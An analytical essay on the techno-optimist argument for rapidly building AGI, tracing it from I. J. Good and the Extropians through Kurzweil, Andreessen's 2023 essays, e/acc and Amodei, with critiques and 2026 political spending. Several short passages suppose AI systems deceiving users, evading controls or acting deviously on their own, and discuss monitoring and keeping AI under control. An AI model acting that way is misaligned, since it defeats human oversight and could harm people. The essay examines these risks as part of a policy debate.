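# The Techno-Utopian Case for Rapid AGI Development and the Objections to It

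## What the argument claims and where it came from

The techno-utopian case for artificial intelligence is that sufficiently capable machines would end material want, cure disease and carry people to other stars, so companies and governments should build them quickly. Investors, heads of AI laboratories and some philosophers defend versions of it. The best-known recent version comes from Marc Andreessen, an American investor who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that AI would let people take on challenges that have so far been impossible, "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel". He concluded that developing AI and spreading it widely is a "moral obligation" to ourselves and our children.

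Andreessen writes about AI in general, but most of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The hoped-for result is radical abundance, in which most goods and services cost so little that material want disappears. People who believe that technological growth is the main source of human welfare, and that society should speed it up, often call themselves techno-optimists, as Andreessen does.

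Opponents use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend, and alignment is the work of preventing that. But in Andreessen's essay, published on the website of his firm, a16z, "AI alignment" mostly means attempts to stop AI systems from producing speech that some people consider harmful, so his attack on alignment is largely an attack on censorship. He responds separately to the fear of misaligned machines, by denying that software can have goals.

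### Five premises and a conclusion

Holders of the view rarely set it out step by step, and they lean on different parts of it. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI would bring the promised goods.
2. Those goods would reach most people.
3. Building AGI in haste adds little danger, compared with building it slowly.
4. Whatever danger haste does add is worth accepting.
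5. Delay would forfeit a large part of the goods.

From these it follows that companies and governments should build AGI as fast as possible.

The conclusion does not follow from Premise 1 alone. Suppose a drug company has a compound that cures a disease. Whether the company should skip the remaining trials and ship it next week also depends on whether patients could get the drug, how many of them an undiscovered side effect would kill, whether those deaths would be acceptable, and how many patients would die while the trials ran. Even if the drug is equally effective in both cases, skipping the trials may well be justified in an epidemic with no other treatment but almost certainly isn't for a mild complaint that already has a decent remedy.

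A small piece of arithmetic shows how premises 3, 4 and 5 fit together. Let *B* be the value of the goods that people would lose by waiting, Δ*p* the extra probability of catastrophe that comes from not waiting, and *L* the size of the loss if the catastrophe happens. Haste is then the better bet if

*B* > Δ*p* × *L*.

Premise 5 makes the left side large, and Premise 3 makes Δ*p* small. Premise 4 is the claim that the left side is still larger after multiplying. If a catastrophe would destroy a thousand times as much value as the delay would, rapid development does more harm than good in expectation once it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points.

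Δ*p* measures the danger that haste adds, which can differ greatly from the total danger. Someone could think AGI extremely dangerous and still accept premise 3 because they think waiting would not make it any safer. Appeals to foreign rivals use this reasoning. Andreessen calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all and urges the West to drive AI into its economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can". If a rival will build the same machine on its own schedule, slowing down at home adds less safety than it seems to, and might add none.

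Premises 3 and 4 can also partly substitute for each other. A techno-optimist who puts Δ*p* near zero hardly needs premise 4, but one who grants a sizeable Δ*p* must rely almost entirely on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to quantify this second case.

The inequality leaves out two complications. It compares totals, so a world in which a few thousand people own all the gains could satisfy it, and premise 2 has to rule that out. *B* also differs from one promised good to another. If a cure for cancer arrives ten years late, the people who died of cancer in the meantime have lost it permanently, but it is much less obvious that anyone loses much if a voyage to another star leaves ten years late. A techno-optimist who argues from medicine therefore has a stronger claim to premise 5 than one who argues from interstellar travel, even though Andreessen names both in a single phrase.

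### From Good's last invention to Andreessen

Most of these premises are decades older than Andreessen's essay, and the doubts about them are just as old. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the idea of a superintelligent machine to two mathematicians, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. In 1951, Turing warned that a machine that could think might think better than people do. He said people should "feel greatly humbled" even if they could still switch it off, and he called the prospect a danger that could reasonably cause anxiety.

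Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, treated the same prospect as a reason to hurry. His opening sentence ties the survival of man to the "early construction" of such a machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design one better than itself, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good therefore wrote, in his most famous line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Alignment researchers now work on roughly that condition.

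Good also tried, half in jest, to put a monetary value on his machine, in an early calculation similar to the inequality above. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and used that sum as a unit of value. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, since it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes (£100 million) to build it. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would cover the cost. But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might instead make the human race redundant. That uncertainty matters because, by the same reasoning, a tiny chance of an equally enormous loss could rule out the attempt, and the calculation doesn't show which chance is bigger.

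Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted the prediction in his essay *Technological Singularity*.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a physical route to abundance. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) imagined machines that assemble products molecule by molecule. In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler (2013) called the technique atomically precise manufacturing and argued that it would produce far more of what people want at a lower cost, with solar panels as cheap as cardboard. The evidence included prototype circuit boards made of millions of precisely arranged atoms, a real achievement, but very far from supporting an industrial civilisation. Machine intelligence might speed up the invention of this technique, but the abundance Drexler described would come from the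 manufacturing itself.

A group called the Extropians joined these strands into a philosophy of life. Cordeiro's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the philosophy's formal introduction to 1988. The group's leading figure was Max More (born Max O'Connor). Members used "extropy" to mean a system's intelligence, vitality and capacity to grow. A portrait in the Ottawa Citizen (1995) described a blend of free-market economics, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). The group also had T-shirts and a greeting, "Upward and Outward!"

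In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) asked for an unlimited lifespan and expansion into the universe, and trusted free markets more than experts to direct the effort. In a later edition, More (1998) wrote of using science to accelerate the passage beyond the human condition and saw "no shortage of resources" that would prevent growth. All of Andreessen's promises appear in these editions in some form.

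Both editions contain only part of his conclusion. In each, More favours "surging ahead" over stagnation, but also "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". The two phrases appear within a few sentences of each other, and he doesn't say what to do when they conflict. The Extropians would have disliked the label "utopian", since the 1998 edition rejects plans for a perfect society in favour of an open framework in which people try different arrangements by consent.

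The inventor Ray Kurzweil added a timetable in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that people misjudge the future because they assume the present rate of change will continue. In his account, technology grows exponentially, with each advance helping to produce the next, and the rate of exponential growth also rises. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Machine intelligence, he predicted, would pass human intelligence within a few decades. A rupture he called the Singularity would follow, in which immortal people would run as software and intelligence would spread across the universe at the speed of light.

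According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of these forecasts, Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will do "everything that any human being can do" and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. (The account is unrelated to the essay of the same title by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.) According to the same account, Kurzweil regards his law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable.

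That claim fits awkwardly with a call for haste, because if the Singularity is coming anyway, there's no obvious need to push for it. Andreessen seems to have noticed this problem, or at least he avoided it. In his second essay of 2023, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Its purpose, according to a passage that a critic quotes for the Genetic Literacy Project, is to ensure that Kurzweil's law comes true. Andreessen has made Kurzweil's forecast into a goal, which, unlike a forecast, needs a moral argument.

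*Abundance* (2012), by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler, came between the two. They gave the idea a more practical form, arguing that fast-improving technologies could bring clean water, food, energy, schooling and medicine to everyone on Earth within a generation. Their book focused on the world's poor, which makes it a closer ancestor of premise 2 than Kurzweil's curves.

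A political movement in the United States also uses the word "abundance", but with a different meaning. Its best-known writers are the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, and it focuses on housing, energy and the government's ability to get things built. An organiser of the movement's annual conference, writing in the Breakthrough Journal, traces it to the shortages and inflation of the pandemic years and counts the ROAD to Housing Act and hundreds of state bills on housing and energy permits among its successes. The movement holds that scarcity comes largely from rules and institutions that legislators could change without new technology.

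The two kinds of abundance partly overlap. The same organiser lists both "constructing the Machine God" and fixing the housing crisis among the movement's tasks. Andreessen names housing, education and health care as the sectors most resistant to new technology, and blames government for much of that resistance. But if permits and local opposition keep homes scarce, a more intelligent machine will not make homes cheap until someone changes the permits. That counts against reading premise 1 as a claim about intelligence alone.

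As of late 2026, nobody has built a system that experts generally agree is AGI. But Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to rely on artificial neural networks, learn from positive and negative reinforcement as a child does, and handle ordinary language with ease, which fairly describes the language models behind today's chatbots. In 2023, Andreessen pointed out that anyone could already use one for free. The leading systems now write working software, solve research problems in mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The people who build them disagree about how close they are to AGI. Kurzweil's predicted date for a machine that can do anything a person can do is three years away, and companies and governments are already making choices about how fast to develop AI that Good could only speculate about.

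## Andreessen's case for building AI as fast as possible

Andreessen argues that both large AI companies and start-ups should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can". He says this in the plan that closes *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay arguing that AI is good and that the people who fear it are wrong. In his manifesto that October, he argues more broadly for economic growth and presents AI as its newest and most powerful source.

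### Intelligence as a lever

Andreessen starts with research showing that more intelligent people do better at almost everything researchers have measured, including school, work, health, parenting and settling conflicts. He calls this the best-validated finding in social science. He then argues that people used their intelligence to create science, medicine, art and philosophy, and that without it they would still be subsistence farmers. Because AI adds machine intelligence to human intelligence, he concludes that it should improve everything human intelligence has improved.

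Andreessen expects AI to give every child an endlessly patient tutor and every adult an adviser. Scientists, doctors, artists and leaders would each have a capable collaborator. He thinks helping leaders may matter most, because their better decisions benefit everyone under them. He even expects AI to make war less deadly by helping commanders, who make terrible decisions under pressure and with poor information, to decide better.

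The reasoning is attractive because it is general. A new drug treats one disease, but a problem-solving tool helps in any field held back by unsolved problems. A modest improvement across every field could be worth more than a huge one in a single field. Much of his list doesn't need AGI, since an AI could be a good tutor or research assistant without being able to do nearly all human intellectual work. That makes premise 1 easier to accept for AI in general, but it gives less support to a race for AGI.

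The first step has a weakness. Studies of individuals compare people within one society, and some of the outcomes are competitive. A cleverer applicant gets the better job, but if every applicant became cleverer by the same amount, the number of top jobs wouldn't increase. Health and scientific discovery aren't competitive, so the argument is much stronger for them than for income or status.

Andreessen also overstates past progress. He writes that intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, but economic historians' estimates of income per person suggest a rise closer to a hundredfold, even in the richest countries. Those estimates miss some gains, such as antibiotics, which no one in the ancient world could buy. A hundredfold rise would still be enormous, so his argument does not depend on the larger figure.

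### From growth to abundance

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) treats AI as part of a theory of economic growth. He says growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. Economists would add a fourth source, the accumulation of capital such as machines and buildings. Omitting it doesn't undermine his conclusion, because capital alone can't sustain growth either. In the standard model of growth, each extra machine adds less output than the one before.

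Andreessen expects markets to steer the technology. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that knowledge of what people want and what things cost is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, so no central planner could collect it. Prices convey this knowledge, and firms that guess wrong lose customers. He calls markets and technology together the "techno-capital machine", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Land. In his account, invention lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on new things, and this new demand pays for more invention. He also claims that the process creates jobs and that the public receives nearly all of the gains.

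The last part of the theory concerns energy. Intelligence leads to new ways to produce energy, and energy runs the machines that supply intelligence. Andreessen wants to drive this loop "to infinity", beginning with nuclear fission, until physical goods are as cheap as pencils. This abundance would allow a population of perhaps 50 billion or more, and more people would have more ideas. He argues that slowing AI down would cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

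Taken literally, the energy target runs into physics. He proposes raising everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiplying that by 1,000. Americans use energy at a rate of about 9 kilowatts each, so the total for eight billion people would be

8 × 10⁹ people × 9 × 10³ watts × 1,000 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ watts.

The Earth absorbs about 12 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, however cleanly they produce it, so the planet would have to shed about 60% more heat than it does now, which would warm it by something like 30°C. Andreessen could reply that such a rich civilisation would move its heavy industry into space, and the calculation is no objection to using two or even ten times as much energy. But it does show that the loop has limits he leaves out.

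Andreessen denies being a utopian. He says he holds what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the "constrained vision", in which people are flawed, knowledge is limited and improvement is gradual. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded a few weeks after the June essay, the analyst Ben Thompson suggested that Andreessen was constrained about the dangers of AI and unconstrained about its benefits. Andreessen replied that the benefits would also come one step at a time, as engineers build something, test it, find its faults and work out how to contain the risks.

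That is a sensible account of engineering, and probably his best answer to the charge of recklessness. But he argues only for building in steps, and doesn't say how quickly they should follow one another. If each step depends on what the last test revealed, developers have to leave time for the test. In the manifesto, Andreessen also lists "risk management" among the names of a six-decade campaign of demoralisation, although finding and containing risks is what he described to Thompson.

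### Baptists, bootleggers and untestable fears

Andreessen explains the widespread opposition to AI partly as moral panic. He points to Pessimists Archive, a project that collects past fears about technologies such as electric light, cars and radio.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that very different groups often support the same regulation. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for the day. Andreessen applies this theory to AI, using Prohibition as his example. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their AI models for anyone to use. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and the result is regulatory capture,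 in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Andreessen's main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says that reformers promised an end to banks that were "too big to fail", but that the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. Their size is weak evidence of capture, because some of the biggest mergers, such as JPMorgan's purchase of Washington Mutual, happened in 2008, before the law existed. He would need to show that the law itself favoured large banks over small ones, perhaps because only large banks could easily afford to comply.

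The same thing could happen in AI. A $10 million licence would be a minor expense for Google but would put most start-ups out of business. But legislators could exempt small developers, so the risk of capture is a reason to write rules carefully as well as to have fewer of them. Andreessen also grants that the Baptists may sometimes be right and that questioning people's motives is not enough.

Andreessen replies that the fear of AI causing human extinction is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. These are fair questions, and people who want to restrict AI ought to have answers to them. But any forecast about something unprecedented is hard to test as a whole, including his own forecast of an endless upward spiral. Researchers can test parts of the extinction forecast, such as whether AI systems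 deceive their users or evade controls.

When Thompson put the same question to him, asking for a hypothesis that would support his own position, Andreessen answered that existing systems were not seizing control of their computers. He said he would change his mind if an AI did devious things of its own accord, such as building its own chip factories or paying a hitman to kill him. So he accepts that evidence could support the fear, but his examples would appear very late. A society that waited for an AI to build its own chip factories would have little time left to act.

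His argument is stronger when he attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until someone shows that it is safe. Caution does harm too, and the harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people whom a missing technology would have saved. His example of nuclear power is a good one, because countries that turned away from it burned more coal, and coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. (He is wrong that the principle was invented to stop nuclear power. Historians usually trace it to West German environmental law of the 1970s.) But nuclear power was a good bet because its worst accidents were survivable, and people disagree about whether the same is true of AGI.

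### Misuse, the risk he accepts

Andreessen rejects the claims that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, end employment or cause ruinous inequality, but he agrees that it will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He argues that a ban wouldn't prevent this because AI is mathematics and code, which anyone can copy, and only a tyrannical world government could stop it from spreading.

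Andreessen proposes two remedies for the misuse of AI. The first is to enforce existing laws, since hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and to outlaw any new misuse that comes up. The second is to use AI for defence. For example, engineers can counter fake videos by building systems that attach cryptographic signatures to real ones. He wants governments and companies to work together "vigorously" on such defences and to extend the effort to disease, malnutrition and climate.

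Criminal law works mostly by deterrence, so it does least against people who don't expect to be caught or don't care, including some of the terrorists and hostile states on Andreessen's list. Defensive AI is more promising, but whether it is enough depends on the kind of attack. A company can fix a software flaw within hours of finding it. Someone who releases a new virus needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to detect it, make a vaccine and get it to billions of people. Andreessen says there is "no question" that a world full of AI would be safer than today's, but he never compares attack and defence in any particular field. The pace of AI development also matters, because defenders need time to put their tools in place before attackers get theirs.

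### The accelerationists' argument from physics

Some of the manifesto's language comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement. Andreessen includes two pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, among the manifesto's "patron saints". Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, is behind the first. The two accounts published the movement's theory in 2022 as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

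Their argument starts with thermodynamics. The second law says that the total entropy, or disorder, of a closed system never falls. Order can still grow in one place if enough heat flows out of it, which is how living things manage to exist. The physicist Jeremy England made this more precise in 2013. For a change that a system can undergo in either direction, he derived the inequality

*Q*/*kT* + Δ*S* ≥ ln(*p*₁/*p*₂).

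Here *Q* is the heat released into surroundings at temperature *T*, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, Δ*S* is the change in the system's internal entropy in units of *k*, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the change and of its reversal. A bacterium that divides is extremely unlikely to merge back into one, so the right-hand side is large and division must release heat or raise internal entropy. England then conjectured that matter with a steady supply of outside energy often organises itself in ways that absorb and release that energy well.

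Verdon and his co-author extended the conjecture to civilisations. Intelligence and markets help a society find usable energy and consume it on a growing scale, so they read the growth of intelligent civilisation as something the universe favours, and conclude that people should help it along. They also say they have no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

England's inequality sets a minimum on the heat that an irreversible change must release, but it doesn't imply that systems releasing more heat will prevail. Even if they did, the larger problem would remain that facts alone don't imply anything about what people ought to do, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century. Bodies tend to decay, for example, but that doesn't mean doctors should speed up the process. Turning stored energy into heat very efficiently doesn't make something good either,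 since a wildfire does that, and a population of machines that had replaced humanity might too.

Accelerationists usually answer by appealing to selection. They argue that societies that embrace growth will outlast those that don't, so anyone who wants their values to survive should embrace it too. This is a better argument because it adds the missing premise, a wish to survive. But it also depends on premise 3, that building AGI in haste helps a society survive, which thermodynamics can't settle. An accelerationist could instead hold that more life and more intelligence are good in themselves. Many people would agree, but that argument rests on ethics, and physics adds very little to it.

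Fortune (2023) called the manifesto effective-accelerationist but granted that its vision was attractive. Andreessen shares the movement's enthusiasm for energy, and he makes a similar leap when he writes that he believes in competition because he believes in evolution. But he leaves out the thermodynamics and insists that the techno-capital machine is "pro-human" and works for people, whereas Verdon's theory gives no reason to prefer a future with people in it.

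### Objections to the two essays

Critics of the manifesto often complain that Andreessen defends obvious claims in order to sell doubtful ones. A commentator in Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* said that anyone could broadly agree with parts of it, since progress is usually good, but that the problems were in the details. Most people agree that technology has made life better, but far fewer would accept Andreessen's claim that more technology can solve every material problem, including those that technology creates.

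The literary scholar Alan Jacobs annotated Andreessen's June essay almost line by line. He complained that its list of what intelligence has achieved leaves out weapons, since people can use intelligence for harmful purposes as well as good ones. Jacobs made the same point about war, arguing that commanders sometimes kill deliberately and that an AI adviser would also help a leader who wanted to kill as many people as possible.

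Andreessen has a partial reply, because he thinks nuclear weapons did good by ending the Second World War and preventing a third. Even if he is right, the example fits AI badly. Nuclear deterrence has so far worked among a handful of states that can threaten each other, and plutonium is hard to get. Andreessen himself stresses that code is nothing like plutonium, and he wants AI in everyone's hands, with no legal barriers to open-source models.

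Jacobs also described what he called a "bait and switch". Early in the essay, Andreessen calls AI tutors "infinitely compassionate", but when he turns to extinction, he says AI is only code and wants nothing. These descriptions are consistent if "compassionate" refers to behaviour. A chatbot might comfort people without feeling anything, and Andreessen cites evidence that some medical chatbots already seem more empathetic than doctors. But a chatbot might also do harm without wanting to, so the absence of feelings does not show that AI is safe.

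Andreessen rejects the idea of a highly intelligent machine with a stupid goal, because he thinks such a machine would see that the goal was stupid. Yet he also expects highly intelligent machines to have no drives at all. Thompson asked him whether this view, like the one he rejects, separates intelligence from motivation. Andreessen compared his opponents' theory to Marxism and didn't really answer the question.

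Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology and, if so, where those people were in Pessimists Archive. Many people have. Public-health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and two chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. A collection of false alarms can't show what share of past alarms came true, which one would need to know to judge how much weight a new alarm deserves. Nor can the record help in judging warnings of extinction, since nobody would survive to record a correct one.

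Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have had bad outcomes and that a moral panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. The archive is therefore a good reason to stay calm and look at the details of each case, but his case for building AI as fast as possible needs more than that.

### His position since 2023

Andreessen hasn't withdrawn any of this. On 1 January 2026, his firm reposted an October 2023 conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto. But he now puts more of his effort into politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and described American technological supremacy as a political issue "on par with any other". They backed Donald Trump's re-election campaign the same month.

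He has also revised his view of where AI stands. On Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2026, according to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026), Andreessen said that several companies had reached AGI at about the same time earlier in the year. By AGI he meant AI as smart as a person, and he based the claim on getting better answers from AI 99% of the time than from almost any expert he could consult. Answering an investor's questions is a narrower test than doing nearly all human intellectual work, so one can accept his experience and still doubt that AGI has arrived. If he is right, it would be pointless to ask whether to build AGI quickly, and the remaining question would be how fast to move towards superintelligence.

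Rogan also asked him to make the case for AI to the public. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile, describes Andreessen stammering for about thirty seconds before calling AI an alchemy that turns sand into thought, a line from the manifesto. He gave no example of anyone whose life AI would improve. His poor performance is little evidence against his argument, and his examples of AI tutors and research assistants would have been a better answer. He was more specific about work. He told Rogan that programmers would soon manage thousands of bots that never get sick or complain to HR, as reported in Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*. According to his firm's summary, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026) presented AI as augmenting people more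 than replacing them.

Andreessen now sounds more cautious about the speed of change than he did in 2023, when he wrote of an approaching "intelligence takeoff". Andreessen Horowitz's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises his view that both utopians and doomers expect change to come too quickly, because a world of eight billion people is messy. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he said that regulation, policy and infrastructure are in many cases bigger barriers to change than technology.

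Andreessen can consistently believe that AI is as smart as a person and that society will be slow to use it, but slow adoption weakens the case for rushing to build more powerful systems. If licensing rules or a shortage of electricity keep hospitals from using the AI that already exists, removing those obstacles would help patients more than a smarter model next year. Andreessen wants both faster adoption and faster development, but his recent remarks support faster adoption much more directly.

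### Political money and the investor's interest

Andreessen has spent a great deal of money to advance his views. Leading the Future, a political committee his firm helped found in 2025, supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation that would override state laws. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were among the donors who gave the committee its first $50 million. Its strategy was to run advertisements on subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if they never mentioned AI. The committee had $125 million by the time Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which drew on federal election records.

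That was part of more than $115.5 million in political giving by the firm, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. The total included $47.5 million for a cryptocurrency committee and $12 million for Trump's committee. Elon Musk later overtook the firm as a donor by a wide margin. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, reported that most of the two partners' money went to Republicans.

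The results in November were mixed, as the figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* show:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| AI-industry backers | Andreessen and others | Anthropic and others |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
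| Contest over Alex Bores, author of New York's AI law | $8 million against him; he lost | $15 million for him |

The 41 wins are less impressive than they look, because many of the winners held safe seats. Most of the committee's candidates in close races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reported that Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028.

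All this strengthens Jacobs's last objection, that Andreessen questions everyone's motives except his own, although he will become much richer if AI succeeds. His firm has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups. Thompson raised the same worry at the start of his interview with Andreessen, saying that venture capitalists tend to promote whatever they have invested in. Andreessen joked that none of Thompson's other guests would do such a thing. He later said that the industry had a duty to explain itself.

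Andreessen's financial interest in AI doesn't make his argument false. Readers can check most of what he says about growth, prices and regulation against the evidence, regardless of what he stands to gain. He may also have invested in AI because he already believed it would transform the world.

Andreessen's motive matters more where readers have to rely on his judgement, as they do for his claim that the dangers are small. A venture fund can lose only what it invests but can gain many times that amount, so an investor can profit from risks that are bad for everyone else. This applies to fraud or cyberattacks, where other people would bear most of the harm, but much less to extinction, which would kill him too.

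Andreessen's theory of Baptists and bootleggers applies to companies on both sides of the debate over regulation. Anthropic sells AI and pays for a campaign to regulate it, which is the pattern he tells readers to distrust. But companies can also capture regulation by preventing it. Spider's Web cites a February 2026 Bloomberg report that White House officials and Republican congressional aides call Andreessen's firm before they do anything involving AI. A former official said the firm's chief lobbyist effectively had a veto over proposed rules, which the White House denies. Andreessen also sits on the president's council of science advisers.

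Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, argues that access of this kind was the aim all along. He cites Andreessen's years on the board of Meta, a large company, and a 2024 podcast in which the two partners complained at length that President Biden and the head of the securities regulator wouldn't meet them. This reading of their motives is plausible, but people who sincerely believed that bad policy was stifling start-ups would want those meetings too.

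## Optimists who want safeguards or a slower pace

Several heads of leading AI companies promise nearly as much from AI as Andreessen does but don't accept his conclusion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has explained his position at the greatest length. He agrees that advanced AI would bring enormous benefits (premise 1), but he has moved steadily away from premise 3, which holds that haste adds little danger.

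### How much intelligence can do

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes about "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

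Andreessen treats intelligence as a lever that improves everything. Amodei asks how much it improves each thing, and borrows a tool from economics to find out. The marginal return to an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings while the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, once intelligence is plentiful, something else will hold a project back, and Amodei suggests five candidates:

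- The physical world moves at its own speed. Cells grow no faster for a clever biologist, and an experiment that builds on an earlier one has to wait for its result.
- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, however intelligent the forecaster.
- Human beings impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks some of these do harm, and mentions nuclear power as a technology that regulation or misplaced fear held back.
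- Physical laws set limits that no one can get around, such as the speed of light.

Some arithmetic shows how strongly such limits can bind. Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop, of which researchers spend six thinking and four waiting for experiments and trials. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes

6/100 + 4 ≈ 4.1 years.

Thinking a hundred times faster makes the project about two and a half times as fast, and thinking even faster could not get it below four years. Amodei expects the gain to grow over time, because good researchers also find ways to shorten the wait. They might, for example, invent a cell-culture test that replaces one on live animals.

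He asks whether people could have made important discoveries sooner, to judge how far a lack of intelligence held them back. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This suggests they lacked an idea more than equipment. But hindsight makes the example look stronger than it is, since CRISPR was one of many bacterial oddities and nobody knew in advance which would prove useful. A cleverer biologist would probably have found its use sooner, but might also have spent years studying some of the others.

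Amodei is confident enough in this reasoning to predict cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. But in a footnote to the 2024 essay, he guessed that although powerful AI would probably help build still more powerful AI, diminishing returns would make the effect smaller than people imagined.

His own framework gives a reason to doubt that guess. AI research is mostly software, so it needs no animals or clinical trials, though its experiments need a lot of computing power. Hacking is also mostly software. If intelligence brings the fastest gains where physical constraints are weakest, some of the dangers of AI are likely to arrive before most of the cures.

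### From transparency to a slower pace

In January 2026 Amodei published a companion essay on the dangers, "The Adolescence of Technology". He described a "rite of passage" that would "test who we are as a species" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The journalist Jeremy Kahn thought the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the remedies included a "constitution" of values that a model keeps in mind during training, constant monitoring of models, and laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices.

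Amodei did not yet ask anyone to slow down, arguing in January that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because other companies or authoritarian states would carry on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that this committed Anthropic to racing on the grounds that others would race anyway. By June, Amodei was worried that politics moved too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

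In September, Amodei changed his mind about the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He had played down this process, known as recursive self-improvement, in his 2024 footnote.

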